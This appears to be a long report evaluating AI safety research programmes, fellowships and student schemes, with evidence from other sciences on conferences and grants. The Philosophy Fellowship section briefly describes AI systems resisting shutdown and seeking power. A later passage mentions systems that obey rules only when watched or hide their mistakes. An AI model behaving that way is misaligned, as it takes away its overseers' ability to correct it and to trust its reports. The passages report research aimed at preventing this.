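Ryan Kidd helps run MATS, a larger programme that pairs mostly early-career researchers with alignment mentors. In 2024 he gave PIBBSS $25,000 from the budget he had to distribute through the funding platform Manifund, and explained his decision in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024).

Kidd supported PIBBSS partly as insurance in case alignment turned out to be much harder than he thought. The field would then need basic research, which few others were funding because mainstream safety funders had moved towards applied work on current systems. He still thought that MATS, which supports basic and applied research in about equal parts, had the better overall strategy. But he also thought the field was short of "connectors", his term for people who turn a theory into something others can test and sometimes start a new line of research. He did not think MATS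 was good at producing them, because it chose people to suit its mentors' existing projects and lasted only ten weeks, when a connector might need one to two years. He argued that PIBBSS had a decent record of finding experienced academics outside computer science, citing Shai and Weil.

Kidd's praise is more convincing because PIBBSS competes with his own programme for money. The argument about time supports the affiliate programme much better than the fellowship, which is only two or three weeks longer than MATS. Kidd also admitted that he did not know how to evaluate this kind of basic research and preferred to defer to experts. Since he then named PIBBSS as well placed to provide that expertise, his grant relied partly on the judgement of the people who received it.

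His main worry was that PIBBSS would drift from unusual ideas towards mainstream interpretability, where raising money was easier. Ammann, who had recently stepped down as director, replied that she had not been entirely happy with the research from the first two years. She had seen many appealing theories come to nothing because nobody had found a way to test them. She wanted about 10% to 15% of fellows to work on experimental machine learning, and would start to worry if the share rose above 20%. A mentor who works on interpretability agreed that a few such fellows would help everyone else, and added that PIBBSS admits people whom more selective programmes might turn away.

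Adam Scholl, another commenter, asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, none of whom seemed to depend on quick experiments with the technology of the day. Lucas Teixeira, then the research director, said it would. He thought Carnot and Shannon had probably learned a good deal from the industries around them, and added that mentors, not he, made the final decisions on summer fellows.

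Kidd's concern has partly come true. By early 2026 PrincInt was hiring engineers for its own interpretability division, which was hurrying to finish papers for NeurIPS. But the fellowship seems to have stayed broad, since it invited linguists and media scholars.

One reader objected to the insurance argument itself, doubting that basic research would be used even in the hard cases. If AI improves slowly, he argued, companies will get by with easier methods, and if it improves very fast, they will already be committed to those methods by the time the methods fail. Kidd answered that theory could still be useful if progress stalled, or if governments halted the most advanced systems and used weaker ones to help solve alignment. In the second case, people would need to understand the theory well enough to check the AI's work. The reader found this the most persuasive reason for such research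 but still hesitated to bet on it. If he is right, PIBBSS could succeed at all four outcome levels and make little difference to safety, because none of them measures whether anyone uses the research.

### Seven months with philosophers

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, ran a narrower programme, the Philosophy Fellowship. It brought about a dozen academic philosophers, from doctoral students to professors, to the city for seven months, more than twice the length of a PIBBSS fellowship. Because they shared a discipline, the fellows could get expert criticism of their drafts from each other, something the only chemist in a PIBBSS cohort could not do.

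Elliott Thornley's work on the shutdown problem came out of this period. An AI system that prefers to keep running will accept a small loss to stop people from switching it off, and one that prefers to be off will try to get itself switched off. Making the system exactly indifferent does not help, because the smallest advantage on either side will give it a preference. Thornley proposed training systems to have no preference between a shorter and a longer life, even when one comes with a small bonus. The idea is close to Ruth Chang's parity. He and several colleagues later trained simple artificial agents to behave this way, so he had moved from argument to experiment and reached the third outcome level.

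Dmitri Gallow, a decision theorist, tested the common claim that almost any intelligent system would seek power, whatever its goals. He modelled an agent with randomly chosen desires and found only modest support for the claim. Such work is useful to the field because it comes from someone with no stake in the answer. Two other fellows, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, wrote about whether AI agents built on language models would be safer than other designs. They also asked whether such agents could have wellbeing, which falls outside AI safety as most people define it because it concerns harm to AI systems.

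Kirk-Giannini later edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety with Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director. Philosophers could now publish on the subject in a journal their own departments respected. To do the same, PIBBSS would need a different journal for each of its many disciplines.

The academic incentives that PIBBSS complained about in 2022 therefore helped the Philosophy Fellowship. A philosopher needs no laboratory or large computer, and an argument about what rational agents would do is a normal philosophy paper. Repeating this with biologists would be harder. The evidence that the fellowship changed what its fellows worked on is also no better than PIBBSS's. Thornley came from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and another fellow, Robert Long, from the Future of Humanity Institute, where colleagues already took risks from AI seriously. Gallow, whose earlier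 work was on causation and decision theory, is more likely to have otherwise written about something else.

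## Summer programmes for undergraduates: ML Safety Scholars and research placements

Unlike the philosophers who spent seven months in San Francisco, most undergraduates have never done research. Many also do not know how a neural network works. Programmes that recruit them can start with a taught course in the skills they lack, or with a research placement, where they learn those skills while working on a project with a supervisor.

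A course is easier to expand, because one teacher can take dozens of students, but students may finish it without finding out whether they are any good at research. On a placement, they can find out within weeks. However, each student takes up a researcher's time, and one who can't yet write the code may spend most of the summer learning how.

| Programme | Design | Places | Length | Who guides the students |
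|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars (2022) | online course | 104 began, 63 finished | 10 weeks | teaching assistants |
| SRAII, University of Southern California (2026) | placement | roughly 10 a summer so far | 10 weeks | faculty, staff and graduate students |
| SUPERB-AI4E, Berkeley | placement | 8 a summer | one summer | faculty |
| ERA, Cambridge (2023) | placement | 31 | 8 weeks | a research manager and an outside mentor |
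| MARS, Cambridge (2026) | placement | more than 20 projects | a week together, then remote until September | outside mentors |

### The ML Safety Scholars course

The Center for AI Safety ran ML Safety Scholars in the summer of 2022, the year before its Philosophy Fellowship. Thomas Woodside, who managed the course, published a long, frank report on it. Applicants needed to know calculus, some programming, and either linear algebra or introductory statistics, but not machine learning.

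Students began with two weeks of machine learning and three of deep learning, the branch that uses large neural networks. They worked through lectures that MIT and other universities had put online, at about three times the normal pace. The next three weeks covered safety, using Dan Hendrycks's material on subjects such as robustness, monitoring and alignment. An optional final project extended the course from nine weeks to ten. Students who completed the course received $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the project.

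The teaching assistants together held 16 office hours a week, spread across time zones. Students had to complete programming assignments and summarise published papers, giving a strength and a weakness of each. The paper summaries were especially popular, and one student said that doing them "felt like I was roleplaying as a researcher".

More than 450 people applied and the centre admitted just over 100, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The graduates came from 40 universities, and about half were in the United States. Woodside did not report their degree subjects, so we cannot tell how many were non-AI students. Many already had some experience of machine learning, since 34% had taken a university course in it and 26% had used it in a job.

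They were even more familiar with AI safety. Two-thirds had read a book on the subject, and 90% had some earlier contact with it or with effective altruism. This is not surprising, because the centre advertised mainly on the EA Forum (effective altruism's main discussion site), on LessWrong and through student groups. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, an analysis for the centre, puts the course's budget at $330,000, or about $5,200 per graduate. Only about six graduates had no earlier contact, so if the purpose was to reach new people, the course cost about $55,000 for each new person.

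### What the graduates' answers can show

All 63 graduates filled in an anonymous survey, because they had to confirm they had done it before they could collect the last of their stipend. Forty-four said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important. Nearly half reported working more than 30 hours a week, and 78% more than 20.

Woodside surveyed only the students who finished. All of them responded, so non-response didn't skew the 70% who said they had come to think the problem more important, but that figure leaves out the 41 students who left. Among everyone who started, the share would be 42% if none of those 41 had come to think the same, and 82% if all of them had. The true share is probably nearer 42%, since 12 of those who left wanted to spend their time on other things. The survey also took place only at the end, so students had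 to judge from memory how their opinions had changed over the summer.

Woodside thinks he should have included more of the case against worrying about AI, such as the counterarguments that Katja Grace of AI Impacts has collected. Students who had mainly read one side would probably move towards it, and the survey can't show whether they would have done so after reading both.

Some graduates said they were less keen to do safety research after the course. Woodside does not count this as a failure, because they had come to test whether the work suited them. First- and second-year students, who had the least experience to judge from, were significantly more likely than others to conclude that they were well suited to safety research.

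Graduates' marks did not correlate significantly with whether they had taken an online machine learning course or advanced mathematics, and earlier training did not predict who dropped out. Students without that training do not seem to have been at much of a disadvantage, although the centre had selected everyone for ability, which makes such differences harder to detect. Programming was more of an obstacle. Woodside found that some students clearly lacked the background they needed, and would ask future applicants for evidence that they could write a fairly large amount of code.

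Anyone could watch the lectures without joining, so the centre was adding money, deadlines and help. In the survey, most graduates said they would not have taken the course without the stipend, though only five said it was their main reason for coming. The stipend therefore probably paid for several hundred hours of study by people who would otherwise have spent the summer earning money elsewhere. This does not show that it produced any additional researchers, because a student who takes a summer job can still study machine learning in the autumn.

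Woodside planned to survey the students in the spring of 2023 about what they had gone on to do, and called this the real test of the programme. The Center for AI Safety does not appear to have published the results. The survey would have been too early to show much anyway, because about 85% of those who completed the programme would still have been undergraduates.

### What went wrong, and why the course ended

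Applicants had to tick a box confirming they were free for 30 to 40 hours a week. Many assumed this was an exaggeration and fell behind when it proved accurate. Each week's assignments were due a week after it ended, so students often did not start that week's lectures until the following week. Woodside extended deadlines for everyone several times, cancelled one assignment and eventually let students miss two others. Without these changes, about six of the graduates would probably not have finished in time.

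Woodside suspected 19 students, nearly a fifth of those admitted, of plagiarism. At least two seemed to have had no interest in the material and to have planned from the start to copy everything, and the centre expelled them without stipends. He wrote that he had naively assumed people involved in effective altruism would not plagiarise, but he found no significant relationship between involvement and plagiarism. Struggling students copied more. He partly blamed the stipend and his own early reluctance to grant extensions, which left students who ran out of time to choose between cheating and leaving.

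Woodside estimates that women's odds of dropping out were 5.5 times as high as men's (80% interval: 2.6 to 12). Some mentioned health, family or other commitments, and he regretted not following up with students who were falling behind, especially women. Only 19% of the graduates were women, so a course with a lighter workload might have reached a more varied group as well as a larger one.

The course covered deep learning too quickly, and the earlier machine learning lectures were less useful. Students fell behind and spent only about two weeks on safety instead of three. The weekly discussions also disappointed him. The centre did not have enough teaching assistants to lead small groups, and in some groups students kept their cameras off and said nothing.

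Woodside expected the next course to be better, but the centre did not hold one in 2023. Its analysts later said that another programme, Intro to ML Safety, had replaced the discontinued course and would probably be more cost-effective. The FTX Future Fund, which had paid for the course, closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. That may have made a second year harder to fund, but the closest the analysts came to giving a reason was cost-effectiveness.

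Intro to ML Safety covers only the safety material. It takes much less time, pays a much smaller stipend and requires students to know machine learning already. This deals with most of Woodside's complaints, since students don't have to rush through deep learning and the smaller stipend gives cheats less reason to apply. But it excludes the students for whom the centre had designed the first five weeks of ML Safety Scholars. A physics student who had never trained a neural network could have joined that programme, but would now have to learn machine learning elsewhere before applying.

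### Placements in university departments

Students on the National Science Foundation's REU placements join a research group for the summer. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute runs one such programme, on Safe and Reliable AI and the Internet (SRAII). It took its first students in the summer of 2026, according to the institute's *About SRAII (ISI's REU)*.

USC Information Sciences Institute's *SRAII* offers ten weeks of research and pays $700 a week, with housing, meals and travel covered. Students must be US citizens or permanent residents and have normally finished their second year. They need not be studying computer science, and students at two-year colleges can apply. About half of those admitted have come from smaller colleges without strong undergraduate research.

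That is an advantage over ML Safety Scholars, where more than a quarter of the graduates came from Georgia Tech, Berkeley, Stanford and Yale, whose students have plenty of other options. But the citizenship rule excludes about half of people like those who took the online course.

The institute has supported 64 undergraduates since 2018, but most or all took part before SRAII began. Its programme was about computer networks and AI from 2018 to 2020, and about a safe, usable, reliable and fair internet from 2021 to 2023. Some of those students published peer-reviewed papers, but counting the students or their papers as results in AI safety would be a mistake. The research may also have changed less than the new title suggests, since a professor who studies how often parts of the internet fail could have supervised students under all three titles without changing direction.

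Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences takes eight students each summer for SUPERB-AI4E ("AI4E" is short for "AI for Engineering"). A University of Illinois listing mentions safety when people work alongside robots, AI systems with provable guarantees, defence against attacks designed to fool a system, and the unpredictability that language models bring to engineering design.

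Engineers at both universities mostly treat safety as reliability, meaning that a system should meet its specification even in bad conditions or under attack. For example, a factory robot's specification might limit it to 25 centimetres a second when a person is within a metre. A student could spend a productive summer proving that the control software never exceeds this limit, or looking for a pattern on a worker's jacket that stops the robot from recognising a person.

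Alignment researchers worry more about systems for which nobody can write an adequate specification, or which have learned to follow the rules only when someone is checking. A proof about the robot's speed doesn't help against an AI research assistant that has learned to hide its mistakes. But the two ideas of safety overlap. The ML Safety Scholars syllabus also included robustness to attack, and Geoffrey Irving had asked Lean users for similar kinds of proofs. Stuart Russell and some of his colleagues at Berkeley work on alignment directly, so a student there could end up on either kind of project.

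Only some of these projects would therefore reach the second outcome level, and a reader would have to look at each one to find out which. It is too early to expect papers from SRAII's first summer.

### The ERA fellowship in Cambridge

The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), which began in 2021, ran a summer research fellowship that students had set up outside any department. Fellows studied threats to humanity's future, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. In *Announcing ERA*, Nandini Shiralkar (2022) explained that a new non-profit, the Existential Risk Alliance, would take over the fellowship from 2023. More than 60% of the roughly 24 fellows in 2022 were undergraduates.

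ERA does not appear to have published the share of undergraduates in later years, or its fellows' degree subjects in any year. Its early fellows included people from outside AI. Of six former fellows ERA profiled after the 2023 summer, one had studied geography, one international relations, one public affairs and one philosophy, politics and economics. Another had combined physics with computer science. But ERA chose those six and warned that they were not representative.

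Oscar Delaney's *Hiring Retrospective* (2023) describes how ERA selected its fellows that year. ERA received 631 applications from 556 people, and nearly half of the applications were for AI projects. It interviewed 80 people and accepted 31. It had planned for about 20 fellows but found so many strong candidates that it added remote places. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* (2023) lists a grant of £661,720 for the fellowship, or about £21,000 per fellow (roughly $26,500).

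ERA told applicants to spend no more than two hours on the form, but 17 successful fellows reported an average of 6.8 hours, and one had spent 20. If all 556 applicants averaged 6.8 hours, they spent about 3,800 hours in total, nearly two years of full-time work, applying for 31 places, though the rejected applicants may have spent less time. Shiralkar had defended the previous year's long form, arguing that it helped people explore the subject, and several applicants had said they learned something from it. Still, Delaney concluded that ERA should shorten the form a little and be honest about how long it takes.

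He also noted that ERA could have a larger counterfactual effect by giving places to people with no other good plans for the summer. ERA decided not to ask applicants about their plans, because that would give them a reason to make their alternatives sound worse. ERA also turned away several people as over-qualified, which fits a programme for beginners but makes it a poor route into AI safety for a postdoc from another science.

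The lessons ERA published from its 2023 summer placement suggest that fellows learned more about the field than about how to do research. On average, they rated the knowledge they gained at 8.4 out of 10 and the research skills at 7.1. ERA held 34 talks and other events with speakers over the eight weeks. Fellows new to the subject seemed to benefit most from the introductory workshop, and many fellows said that meeting each other was among the most valuable parts of the programme. Several wanted more training in research methods, which ERA had found hard to provide because projects on neural networks and projects on treaties need different methods.

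Trinity College Cambridge's *aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship* reports that publication was not the fellowship's main aim, and quotes Shiralkar describing it as a hub for building a community. So a lack of papers would not show that the fellowship had failed by its own standards, though it would leave less evidence at the second outcome level.

### Whether the fellowship changed anyone's plans

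The best before-and-after evidence comes from 2022, when the organisers of CERI and two similar programmes, at Stanford and in Switzerland, gave all their fellows the same questionnaires. At the start, fellows estimated on average about an 80% chance that they would spend at least five years working to reduce existential risk, and this estimate had not measurably increased by the end. They were also no more comfortable taking on a large research project, although they thought they had learned slightly more about research than they would have on an ordinary academic internship.

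One explanation is that people who begin at 80% have little room to rise. The Swiss organisers deliberately admitted some people who were less familiar with the subject, and their fellows began less committed and changed their estimates more, some sharply downwards. At a fourth programme, in Chicago, about two-thirds of fellows were new to existential risk, and the organiser reported a dramatic rise in how important they thought it was. A programme that selects for commitment seems to get people who will stay in the field, but it probably has less influence on whether they stay.

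These results call for some caution because only 50 of the 78 fellows in the three programmes completed the final questionnaire, and the organisers could match only 25 of them to their initial answers. The questions were also about existential risk in general, so a fellow could have moved from climate change to AI without changing the estimate.

ERA's *Alumni outcomes* says that ERA has supported more than 200 fellows and names 27 who work on risks from advanced AI or in related jobs. Four are at the Centre for the Governance of AI and three at the UK AI Security Institute. The list also includes Einar Urdshals, whose research at Timaeus overlapped with Yevgeny Liokumovich's. ERA presents these people as a selection, so at least 27 fellows, or about 13%, reached the third outcome level. The share of all fellows still in the field could be much higher, but determining it would require a full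 list.

In 2023, *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* listed an impact evaluation among its planned topics. The posts collected in *Insights of an ERA* cover selection, research management, the fellowship's culture and the stories of former fellows, but not the evaluation, which ERA said it was conducting internally and might publish separately. When ERA later narrowed its focus to AI, it pointed to the success of its alumni, noting that four of the six it had itself chosen to profile were still working on AI safety.

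Individual stories are more informative when they include what the person was doing beforehand. Iyngkarran Kumar says he very probably would not have had his first job after the 2023 ERA fellowship without it. But he had already spent two years of his degree at Durham reading about risks from AI, organised a reading group and written his dissertation on interpretability. ERA may well have helped him get that particular job, but it is less likely to have determined whether he worked on AI safety at all.

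### A week together and a summer apart

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub, a separate organisation, runs Mentorship for Alignment Researchers (MARS), which requires less time than ERA. USC Thomas Lord Department of Computer Science's *Summer Research Fellowship for Computer Science Students* (2026) advertised that summer's programme. Participants met in Britain for a week in July to start a project and then worked on it remotely until September. Undergraduates, graduate students and people with jobs could all apply. In 2025 the hub asked for 8 to 15 hours a week or more. A participant who did the minimum would spend about 100 hours on a project after the first week, compared with 400 on a ten-week full-time placement.

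Even a week in person may help fellows form useful professional contacts. In the 2022 joint survey, fellows who had worked entirely online could think of about four people from their programme whom they would ask for career help, while those who had met in person for at least part of the summer could think of about ten.

The hub adapted its invitation to each audience. It told computer scientists in Los Angeles about a project on whether language models can predict facts about their own neurons. In a notice from the Oxford Mathematical Institute, it offered mathematicians a project that used category theory, the study of how mathematical structures relate to each other. The UK AI Security Institute had divided its research agenda by discipline for a similar reason.

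The hub has said that earlier participants published at conferences including NeurIPS and ICML, so some of them reached the second outcome level. It did not say how many participants there were, how many of them published, or whether any had come from outside AI. It is too soon for results from 2026.

### Whether the supervisors change too

Students might also draw their professors into AI safety. If those professors then brought in their doctoral students, as Liokumovich planned to do in Toronto, a summer programme would be much more valuable. But Liokumovich had been a fellow himself, whereas an undergraduate would have to influence someone far more senior.

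Most of these programmes give academics little chance to move into AI safety by supervising students. In ML Safety Scholars, the professors appeared in recorded lectures, and teaching assistants supervised the students. ERA and MARS match students with mentors who can already advise on AI safety, many of them at organisations that specialise in it, such as Redwood Research. The students benefit, but supervising a project doesn't bring these mentors into the field because they already work in it.

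At the two REU sites, by contrast, ordinary faculty members supervise the students. To take part, a professor has to think of a question about safe AI that a student could make progress on in ten weeks. The professor can also try out an idea that would be too risky for a doctoral student, since the National Science Foundation pays the undergraduate and nobody's career suffers if the project fails.

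But with only ten weeks, the professor has good reason to choose a project close to existing work, where the data and software are ready. After the student leaves in August, most supervisors probably continue with much the same research, even though the programme's title has changed. Neither site has published evidence about this. One way to check would be to see whether supervisors wrote further papers on the summer's question after the student left. The National Science Foundation could also compare them with professors named in unsuccessful proposals for similar sites.

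A stipend that students can take with them might reach more professors, because a busy professor can more easily accept a student who arrives with funding and a research question. The Center for AI Safety has offered one through its ML Safety Student Scholarship, which pays undergraduates who have found a safety project. The center's analysts rate such stipends far above the course in their model. However, the student first has to find a professor willing to supervise safety research, and professors who already do such research are the easiest to find.

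### From a summer to independent research

The Center for AI Safety's analysts estimate that a student about to start the third year of a degree will finish a doctorate in roughly eight years. Few people run their own research before then, at least in universities. This also makes the third outcome level easier to reach and less informative for undergraduates than for a law professor. Most undergraduates are still students a year after the summer, so being "still in AI safety" may only mean that they go to a reading group.

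Some people advance faster outside universities. Catherine Brewer joined the Cambridge fellowship in 2022, after one year of philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, and studied how governments might use AI for surveillance. Brewer went on to a summer fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, led the governance team of Oxford's student AI safety group, and now works at Coefficient Giving. Reaching this job, which is with a funder and is not a research post, took about four years and no doctorate.

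For those who do want an academic career, training is slow compared with the pace of the field. Graduates of ML Safety Scholars finished the course a few months before the release of ChatGPT, when half of them were about to start the first or second year of their degrees. If the youngest spend four years on a first degree and five on a doctorate, they will be ready to lead their own research in about 2031.

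## Measured effects of conferences, grants and student research in other sciences

None of the AI safety programmes described so far appears to have published results for a randomly chosen comparison group, so nobody can say with much confidence whether participants do safety research because of the programme (the fourth outcome level). Researchers in other sciences have tested conferences, grants and student research more rigorously.

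Some researchers ran randomised experiments, in which a lottery decided who took part or who met whom. Others used natural experiments, in which an event outside anyone's control separates people almost as arbitrarily. If a storm cancels one conference and spares a similar one, the people who miss out have not chosen to stay away, so they are a much fairer comparison than people who never applied.

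### The conference that a hurricane cancelled

The American Political Science Association (APSA) cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. About 3,000 people had planned to present papers. The programme was already public, so researchers could later work out who would have been there.

In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin compared the people listed in the programme of the cancelled 2012 American Political Science Association (APSA) meeting with participants from the three previous years. Political scientists might have been collaborating less anyway, so the researchers also followed participants in the Midwest Political Science Association's annual meeting, a similar event that went ahead every April. Suppose that the share of APSA participants who went on to write with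 another participant fell from 15% to 12% after the cancellation, while the Midwest share fell from 14% to 13%. The researchers would attribute one percentage point of the APSA fall to a general trend and the other two to the cancellation. This method, called difference-in-differences, is reliable only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That is plausible here, because the researchers found no systematic shift in who signed up for either meeting in 2012.

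The study covered 17,467 academics. It excluded papers that appeared soon after each meeting, since their authors had probably done most of the work beforehand. The cancellation reduced a participant's chance of writing with another participant by 16%. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* gives absolute numbers from an earlier version of the study, in which the effect was 18%. The chance was 13.2% without the conference and 15.6% with it, and participants published 548 joint papers instead of the expected 624.

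That difference of 2.4 percentage points is about one person in 42. If ILIAD had the same effect, its 2024 conference would have led about three of its 120 attendees to write with another attendee. The effect could be larger because participants spend five days in a group small enough for everyone to meet, or smaller because many of them already know each other. In political science, the cancellation specifically reduced collaboration between people at different institutions, and the meetings that took place seemed to help people find co-authors outside their existing circles.

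The earlier version also found that the cancellation had a larger effect on people whose research was closely related. Conferences may therefore be better at introducing specialists in the same field who live far apart than at introducing people from different disciplines. AI safety organisers who want to recruit outsiders need introductions across disciplines.

The political scientists who missed the APSA meeting did not later produce fewer papers overall, after adjusting for quality. Missing it mainly changed whom they wrote with. For AI safety, a change of co-author could be enough, because an economist who writes with an alignment researcher instead of another economist has probably redirected some of their work. The study measured co-authorship but not changes of topic, so it cannot show how often this happens. Many political scientists also look for jobs at the APSA meeting, so missed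 interviews may explain some of the change in co-authors.

In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (2020), de Leon and McQuillin, two of the same researchers, tracked 29,142 papers from the two conference series. Four years later, 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting had at least one citation. The researchers estimate that this share would have been 5.7 percentage points higher, an increase of nearly 40%, if the meeting had gone ahead. The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The margin of error runs from almost nothing to about 11 points. The estimate fell to 4.7 points and was no longer statistically significant when they compared only closely matched papers, but rose to 9.1 points when they compared papers by the same author across meetings.

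Less experienced authors and those outside the top ten institutions gained the most. Their extra citations did not come mainly from people who had been at the conference, so presenting a paper probably helped them improve or finish it. Better-known authors gained citations mainly from people in the same session, who had presumably learned about the paper there. A well-known economist who brings a first alignment paper to Berkeley does not fit neatly into either group. They know how to write a paper, but few people there will know who they are, and they may need a good deal of advice about which questions matter.

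APSA assigns every session a discussant to comment on the papers. De Leon and McQuillin think this may partly explain why so much of the benefit came from improving papers, and they expect conferences without discussants to improve papers less. An unconference such as ILIAD does not automatically give a newcomer's work this attention, but organisers could easily assign each newcomer an experienced alignment researcher as a discussant.

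Smaller meetings are more like AI safety events. Chai and Freeman compared people who attended Gordon Research Conferences, a long-running series of small scientific meetings, with similar people who did not, and found more collaboration among those who went. This is weaker evidence than the hurricane study because attendees had chosen to go. A randomised trial of CeMENT, a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors in economics, provides stronger evidence. Participants published more and won more grants than applicants who were randomly turned down. They were already committed to economics, so the trial shows that a short workshop can help people advance in their field, but not that it can persuade them to join another one.

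### Ninety minutes before a grant competition

In November 2011, Harvard Medical School offered up to $800,000 in seed funding, including 15 grants of $50,000, to find new medical uses for advanced imaging such as PET scans. The work required people who understood the scanners and people who understood the diseases, and they usually came from different disciplines. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues helped the school turn the competition into an experiment by randomising which researchers met each other, as they report in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*.

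Applicants had to attend one of three identical evenings. After a half-hour introduction, they went to one of four rooms, each with 28 to 43 people. For 90 minutes they took turns standing beside a poster of their own idea and looking at the others' posters. The researchers had assigned people to rooms at random, so they could compare pairs who shared a room with pairs who came on the same evening but were in different rooms. The 402 participants formed more than 26,000 such pairs.

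Boudreau and colleagues found that sharing a room at the meeting raised the chance that two people would apply for a grant together from 0.16% to 0.28%, an increase of 75%. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, compared with about 11 expected without the meeting. Eight extra pairs is a small basis for a conclusion. The researchers give a range of 4% to 112% for the increase, which was statistically significant in only some versions of their analysis.

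Even so, an effect of this size would be impressive for 90 minutes. It is about a third of the difference associated with working in the same hospital. The participants also had other advantages, since they all worked in the Harvard system, wanted the same grants and could look each other up in an online directory. After the event, everyone received a booklet with every participant's name, contact details and poster. APSA had similarly sent participants its printed programme after the cancellation. In both cases, people who could read about each other but had not met were less likely to work together. The Future of Life Institute's public list of academics interested in AI safety is therefore probably a poor substitute for a meeting.

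The effect came almost entirely from pairs in the same clinical area, such as two people who studied cancer. Such pairs made up 11 of the 19 same-room pairs who applied together, compared with 9 of the 33 pairs from different rooms. The study found no sign that meeting helped people in different clinical areas. But an imaging expert and a clinician seemed to benefit about as much as two clinicians did, although that estimate is very imprecise. A shared problem may therefore matter more than shared training. For example, an economist and a machine learning researcher may be more likely to start a project after one evening together if they both want to know how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisor.

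Meeting did not improve the applications. Reviewers scored those from same-room pairs and other pairs similarly. Two-thirds of all applications included only one person from the event.

A later study, *Engineering serendipity*, followed the same participants' publications for six years and used data from electronic badges that had recorded who talked to whom. Scientists who had met learned more from each other and wrote more papers together if their interests partly overlapped. Those in the same field later cited each other less, perhaps because they saw each other as competitors. This suggests organisers should bring together people who have something in common but are not direct rivals. Someone who studies learning in the brain might be a better match for an interpretability researcher than a geologist or another interpretability researcher.

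The Harvard applicants had about five weeks between the meeting and the deadline, whereas UK AISI held its London conference after the Alignment Project's deadline. The Harvard experiment did not test which order works better, because everyone attended the meeting before applying, but holding the meeting first at least lets people apply with someone they met there.

AI safety organisers could copy the Harvard experiment without turning anyone away. ILIAD, for example, could assign participants to discussion groups at random and check two years later who had written together. But a conference of 120 people contains 7,140 pairs, and at the Harvard rate only about 11 of them would collaborate without any help. With three groups of 40, the organisers would expect about four collaborations within groups by chance, and six or seven if sharing a group had the same effect as at Harvard. They could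 not tell those results apart after one conference, so they would have to combine several years or events.

*Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs* (Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2018) describes a more targeted approach at the University of Florida. The team mapped which researchers had published or won grants together and grouped them into communities. They paired similar communities and randomly chose one from each pair to take part. In each chosen community, they offered project funding to two investigators who had not worked together for three years and whose collaboration would do most to bring the community closer together. A funder could use the same method to pair alignment researchers with economists or physicists at one university. It would then learn whether a new partnership also influenced the colleagues around it, which it could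 not learn from a list of grant winners.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A new collaborator may make it easier for a scientist to change topic, but the scientist still has to learn another literature, find new methods and perhaps buy new equipment. Meanwhile they publish less and lose some of the advantage of being known for their old subject. Economists call these switching costs. A grant has to be large enough, or the new topic attractive enough, to outweigh them.

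The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, sometimes invites proposals on a topic it chooses. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data on who applied and how much money was available to estimate switching costs, measured as how much more the NIH had to offer to attract scientists whose work was further from the topic.

He measured a scientist's distance from a topic by comparing the terms in their published abstracts with those in the NIH's description of the research it wanted, according to a summary of the paper by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group. As a simplified example, if a description contained ten technical terms, a scientist whose abstracts used eight of them would be close to the topic, and one whose abstracts used two would be far away.

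Both money and closeness affected the decision to apply, but closeness mattered much more, as a chart published by the American Economic Association shows. The best-known figure comes from the 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). To move a scientist by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread), a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an additional $1 million a year. Myers called a move of that size "a qualitatively small difference".

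If an extra $1 million a year quadruples a grant, the original grant must be about $333,000 a year. Suppose a cell biologist would consider applying for a grant of that size to work on a topic close to her own. The NIH would have to offer about $1.33 million a year to interest her equally in a topic one standard deviation further away. That is an extra $4 million over four years for her to work on a slightly different question within biology.

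The Alignment Project's average grant is about £450,000, or roughly $300,000 a year over two years, which is less than a third of the extra money in the example. The abstract of the published paper replaces the $1 million with "a substantial amount of funding in expectation", which takes into account the chance of winning as well as the size of the award. At most 7.5% of applicants to the Alignment Project succeeded, so the average applicant's expected funding was at most about £34,000.

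But economists and physicists did apply, and the NIH figure probably overstates what AI safety has to pay. Medical laboratories are expensive, while a theorist has no animals or equipment to replace and can start on a new problem with a few books and a patient colleague. The $1 million is also the figure for a typical scientist, and the UK AI Security Institute needed only a few dozen willing ones from around the world. The most willing are likely to be those whose research is already closest to AI safety, such as Eva Silverstein, who had a method for training neural networks. A modest grant can attract them, but many will not change direction very much.

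The figure may also be too low. Everyone in Myers's data could stay within medical research, keep the same department and publish in journals their colleagues read. A political theorist who takes up alignment may have to give up all three. Myers also studied the decision to apply for a grant, which is easier than changing topic because a scientist can win a grant for one topic and spend much of it on another. If this was common, getting scientists to change topic took more money than getting them to apply.

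These differences make the $1 million a poor guide to AI safety budgets. The finding that closeness matters more than money is probably more useful, because it suggests that a funder may achieve more by rewriting its questions than by enlarging its grants. UK AISI did this when it divided its research agenda by discipline. However, when a funder's questions are closer to what academics already do, academics need to change less to apply. The funder will get more applicants but find it harder to tell which of them are just relabelling their existing work.

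Targeted grants can still be worthwhile despite high switching costs. Myers also found that targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, whose extra output might more than cover the additional expense. In the earlier version of the paper, the costs and benefits of targeted and untargeted research were about the same. Both comparisons concern the amount of research, so a funder who thinks one question is far more urgent than another may reasonably accept less research in return for work on the urgent question.

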